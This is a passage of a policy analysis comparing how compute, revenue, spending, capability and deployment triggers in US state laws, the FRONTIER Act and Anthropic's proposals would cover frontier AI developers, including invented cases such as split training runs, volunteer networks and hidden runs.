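A developer could split its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion, much as compute structuring divides a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. California's SB 53 guards against splitting by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

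That answer works for a parent and its subsidiaries but less well for real partners. Suppose five unconnected companies each spend $300 million on a joint model. Together they spend $1.5 billion, but none of them passes the threshold. A statute would have to treat partners on a joint project as a single developer to cover them. (The example is not from Ball and Ramakrishnan, though they do mention related entities "acting in concert.")

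Developer-size tests would also miss a small developer that built something dangerous, even if it did nothing to avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, size-based rules would still be necessary for the leading companies but would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they doubt that strict limits on owning models would work for long without international agreement.

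This concession matters for decentralized training because a size trigger easily covers a large company that trains in many places but does little to cover a group of small contributors.

### Revenue tests in three states

In California, New York and Illinois, the $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that already meet the compute test. In AGORA's copy of the California statute, smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York also applies some duties to every frontier developer but reserves the most onerous ones, and their civil enforcement, for large developers.

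California counts all revenue, from any business, in the previous calendar year. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would therefore qualify as large because of its grocery sales. A startup that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not qualify until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would apply sooner because it includes planned spending.

New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law also exempted universities doing academic research, JD Supra reports. The amended version replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A laboratory with no revenue that had spent $150 million on training would have counted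 as a large developer under the old test, but does not under the new one.

Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is one such laboratory. It reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). The Institute coined the term "Ilya loophole" for a gap in a law that lets a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models and escape the law's obligations. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 had this loophole because it applied a revenue threshold to frontier developers themselves. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes this departure from the state laws.

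The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that grew out of that draft, closes part of the loophole with three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must file transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, which must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The bill's text, published by the US House of Representatives, counts AI spending however a company's accountants classify it. But the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends $10 billion and has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. The government could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

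### Why a volunteer network has no size

A volunteer network has no revenue to test. Contributors donate computer time, and if the network pays them, as Covenant-72B's did, the money is their income, not the network's. California's affiliate rule does not help, because it adds up the revenue of companies under common control, and strangers who join the same training run do not control one another. If a company with $1 billion in revenue lent the network machines, its revenue would count only if the law treated it as the developer.

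Research spending fails as a test for similar reasons. Donated computers may not appear in anyone's research budget. Even if the network rented every processor, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, fourteen times the American compute threshold of 10^26. A network could therefore train a model well above that threshold and still look small by its research spending.

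Such a network would owe at most the three states' lighter duties. Even those are uncertain under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers an "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and a court might not consider a loose group of volunteers an entity. A legislature that excludes small developers to protect startups therefore also excludes such networks, whether or not it intends to.

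### Anthropic's framework as a combined design

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines compute with two measures of developer size. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also exceeds one of two size limits: $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Only AI revenue counts, so the supermarket chain would not be covered unless it spent heavily on AI research. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a lower revenue cutoff of around $100 million.

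A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. They would publish a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. The risk report would cover every model the company offers to outsiders, which includes small distilled ones. (The company's summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is narrower, since it applies the rules only to models above 10^25 operations.)

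The framework offers several options for stopping a model. In one, an agency could act if a company skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines or bar the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

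The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October 2026 grants a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, the only agency that could ask a judge to halt the model.

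According to these reports, a missing evaluation would no longer be grounds for stopping a model, and automated AI research is not on the list of dangers that justify a block. The draft may also change. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as early and private. The article attributes the size test to the June framework, so the draft may not keep the test. Dropping it would matter in the dispute over the draft's 10^25 threshold, since the size test is what protects small firms.

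### What the critics say about the draft

Most criticism concerns the power to block models. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about harms such as AI-powered fraud. It adds that the bill gives all the power to one agency in an administration friendly to the industry, and could override stronger state laws. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would be fine.

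California uses the same numbers to decide which risks a company must assess and report, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may act. A regulator can ask for a report on a remote danger, but would find it much harder to prove to a judge that a disaster is imminent. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has yet caused damage on that scale. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have justified a block only if the government could show that something far worse was about to follow.

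The draft's testing and reporting duties do not depend on those numbers, which weakens the complaint that the bill ignores smaller harms. But this does not answer the complaint about fraud, because the tests cover only catastrophic risks.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would allow faster action. According to the Canary Institute, its emergency orders would rest on the Commerce secretary's own written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could stop development and internal use as well as deployment, initially for 45 days.

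Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects more broadly that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it would have a licensed outside organization assess whether very large developers' protections are adequate. The Canary Institute estimates that roughly five companies are in that tier.

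### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Adding a test to a law with "and" can only narrow its coverage, because developers must meet every test, while adding one with "or" can only widen it, because meeting one is enough. The states' heavier duties use "and". The EU uses "or", so a model can qualify through its compute or a European Commission decision. Anthropic's test uses both, requiring compute and either revenue or spending.

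The table applies four designs to invented developers. "Research" means yearly spending on AI research, and the revenue is all from AI.

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 | Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Anthropic's test | Compute above 10^26 or research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue $20 billion, research $10 billion, largest model 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
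| Same company, largest model 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| No revenue, research $2 billion, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Revenue $100 million, research $200 million, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Revenue $100 million, research $200 million, largest model 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

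Requiring developers to meet a revenue test as well drops the rich laboratory and the startup, though their models are as large as many that stay covered. Letting a spending test serve as an alternative trigger keeps both and brings in the large company whose models all fall below 10^26, but it would also cover a company that spends $1 billion on AI and produces only mediocre models.

No combination of compute and developer size covers the last developer, even if its small model is excellent at hacking. Only a test of the model itself could cover it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an American bill that would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would develop the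 evaluations. The words "could be modified" help cover abilities that appear only after further training, but somebody must still decide which of many small models to test.

An "and" rule is also easier to evade than an "or" rule with the same tests, because a developer only has to stay below one of them rather than all of them.

### Five triggers on five cases

The comparison that follows is original analysis, not drawn from any source, and its figures are invented. It uses these triggers:

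- **Compute:** the developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a run intended to exceed that.
- **Capability:** in an official test, the model breaks into a simulated company network without human help.
- **Release:** people outside the developer can download the model or use it.
- **Internal deployment:** the developer first lets the model act on computers connected to other systems.
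- **Developer size:** the developer spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The cases are:

- **One campus:** a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations at one site, uses it internally and then sells access to it.
- **Five campuses:** the same company divides the same run equally among five sites.
- **Small, strong model:** a startup that spends $60 million a year uses 4 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The model becomes excellent at hacking, and the startup sells access to it.
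- **Volunteer network:** a coordinator and a few hundred contributors train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights. Each contributor holds a full copy. The model is about three years behind the best ones.
- **Hidden run:** a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on processors rented under other names, and keeps it for its own use.

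Each cell says whether the developer meets the trigger, when, and how a regulator would know.

| Trigger | One campus | Five campuses | Small, strong model | Volunteer network | Hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, when training starts; company's report, checked against site records | Yes, when training starts; same report, records at five sites | No; startup's own figures | No, but yes at the EU's 10^25, during training; coordinator's figures | Yes, when training starts; whistleblowers, chip and payment records |
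| Capability | Yes, at the first official test; test results | Yes, at the first official test; test results | Yes, but only if somebody tests it; test results | Probably not; anyone can test the published weights | Probably, but no official test takes place |
| Release | Yes, when sales begin; public offer | Yes, when sales begin; public offer | Yes, when sales begin; public offer | Yes, at the first upload; public file | No; nothing to see |
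| Internal deployment | Yes, before release; company's notice | Yes, before release; company's notice | Yes, before release; startup's notice | Unclear; contributors can use their copies unobserved | Yes, at first use; insiders only |
| Developer size | Yes, before training; company accounts | Yes, before training; company accounts | No; company accounts | No; no company accounts to check | Yes, before training; company accounts |
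| Who is obliged | The company | The company | The startup | The coordinator, or perhaps whoever uploads the file | The company |

The first two columns give the same answers, even though the dispute began because training was spread over several sites. Each of the five campuses performs 6 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold, but the state laws count the model's total. To check the company's report, the regulator does the same kind of work as for a single site, but more of it, because it has to add up five sets of records.

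The developer-size test covers the hidden run even though the regulator knows nothing about it. The company's duties depend on its total research spending, and a company that spends $1.5 billion a year has investors, tax returns and a large payroll. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the hidden run costs about $140 million, less than a tenth of that budget, so the accounts alone might not reveal it. But if the law requires the company to admit outside evaluators, they could examine all of its computing and might find the run.

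That answer depends on who is hiding the model. An obscure group with $200 million could pay for the same run, and the size cell would change to no. The regulator would then have to rely on whistleblowers and chip records again. A size trigger makes it harder for a big company to hide a model, but it doesn't help the regulator find an organization it doesn't know about.

The small, strong model shows the opposite weakness. Neither the size trigger nor the compute trigger applies when the startup trains it. If the large company in the first column had trained the same model, the model would be equally dangerous, but the size trigger would apply to the company, and company-wide duties could cover it. The release trigger does apply to the startup, but it applies to nearly every developer, so the regulator learns only that there is another model to consider testing.

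For the volunteer network, release is the only trigger clearly met under the American thresholds, and the public weights are excellent evidence of it. Responsibility, in the bottom row, is harder to assign because an anonymous contributor may upload the file before the coordinator does. In Europe the network also meets the compute trigger, since 2 × 10^25 operations is twice the threshold, but the law there also needs a provider to hold responsible.

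The network's capability cell would probably change to yes if its successors were only a few months behind the best models, but the bottom row would be no clearer.

The internal-deployment trigger covers four of the cases, but its evidence is the weakest in the table because it comes only from the developer or its staff. One of the four is the startup, which would owe notices for every model it tries out on a connected computer. Requiring both internal deployment and a minimum developer size would exempt the startup and still cover the other three, including the company with the hidden run.

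The compute and developer-size tests agree in all five cases. The one-campus, five-campus and hidden runs meet both tests, and the other two meet neither. Whether a law joins the tests with "and" or "or" still matters for the hidden run. If the law uses "and", the regulator must prove how many operations the run used before the company has any obligations, whereas with "or" the company's accounts are enough.
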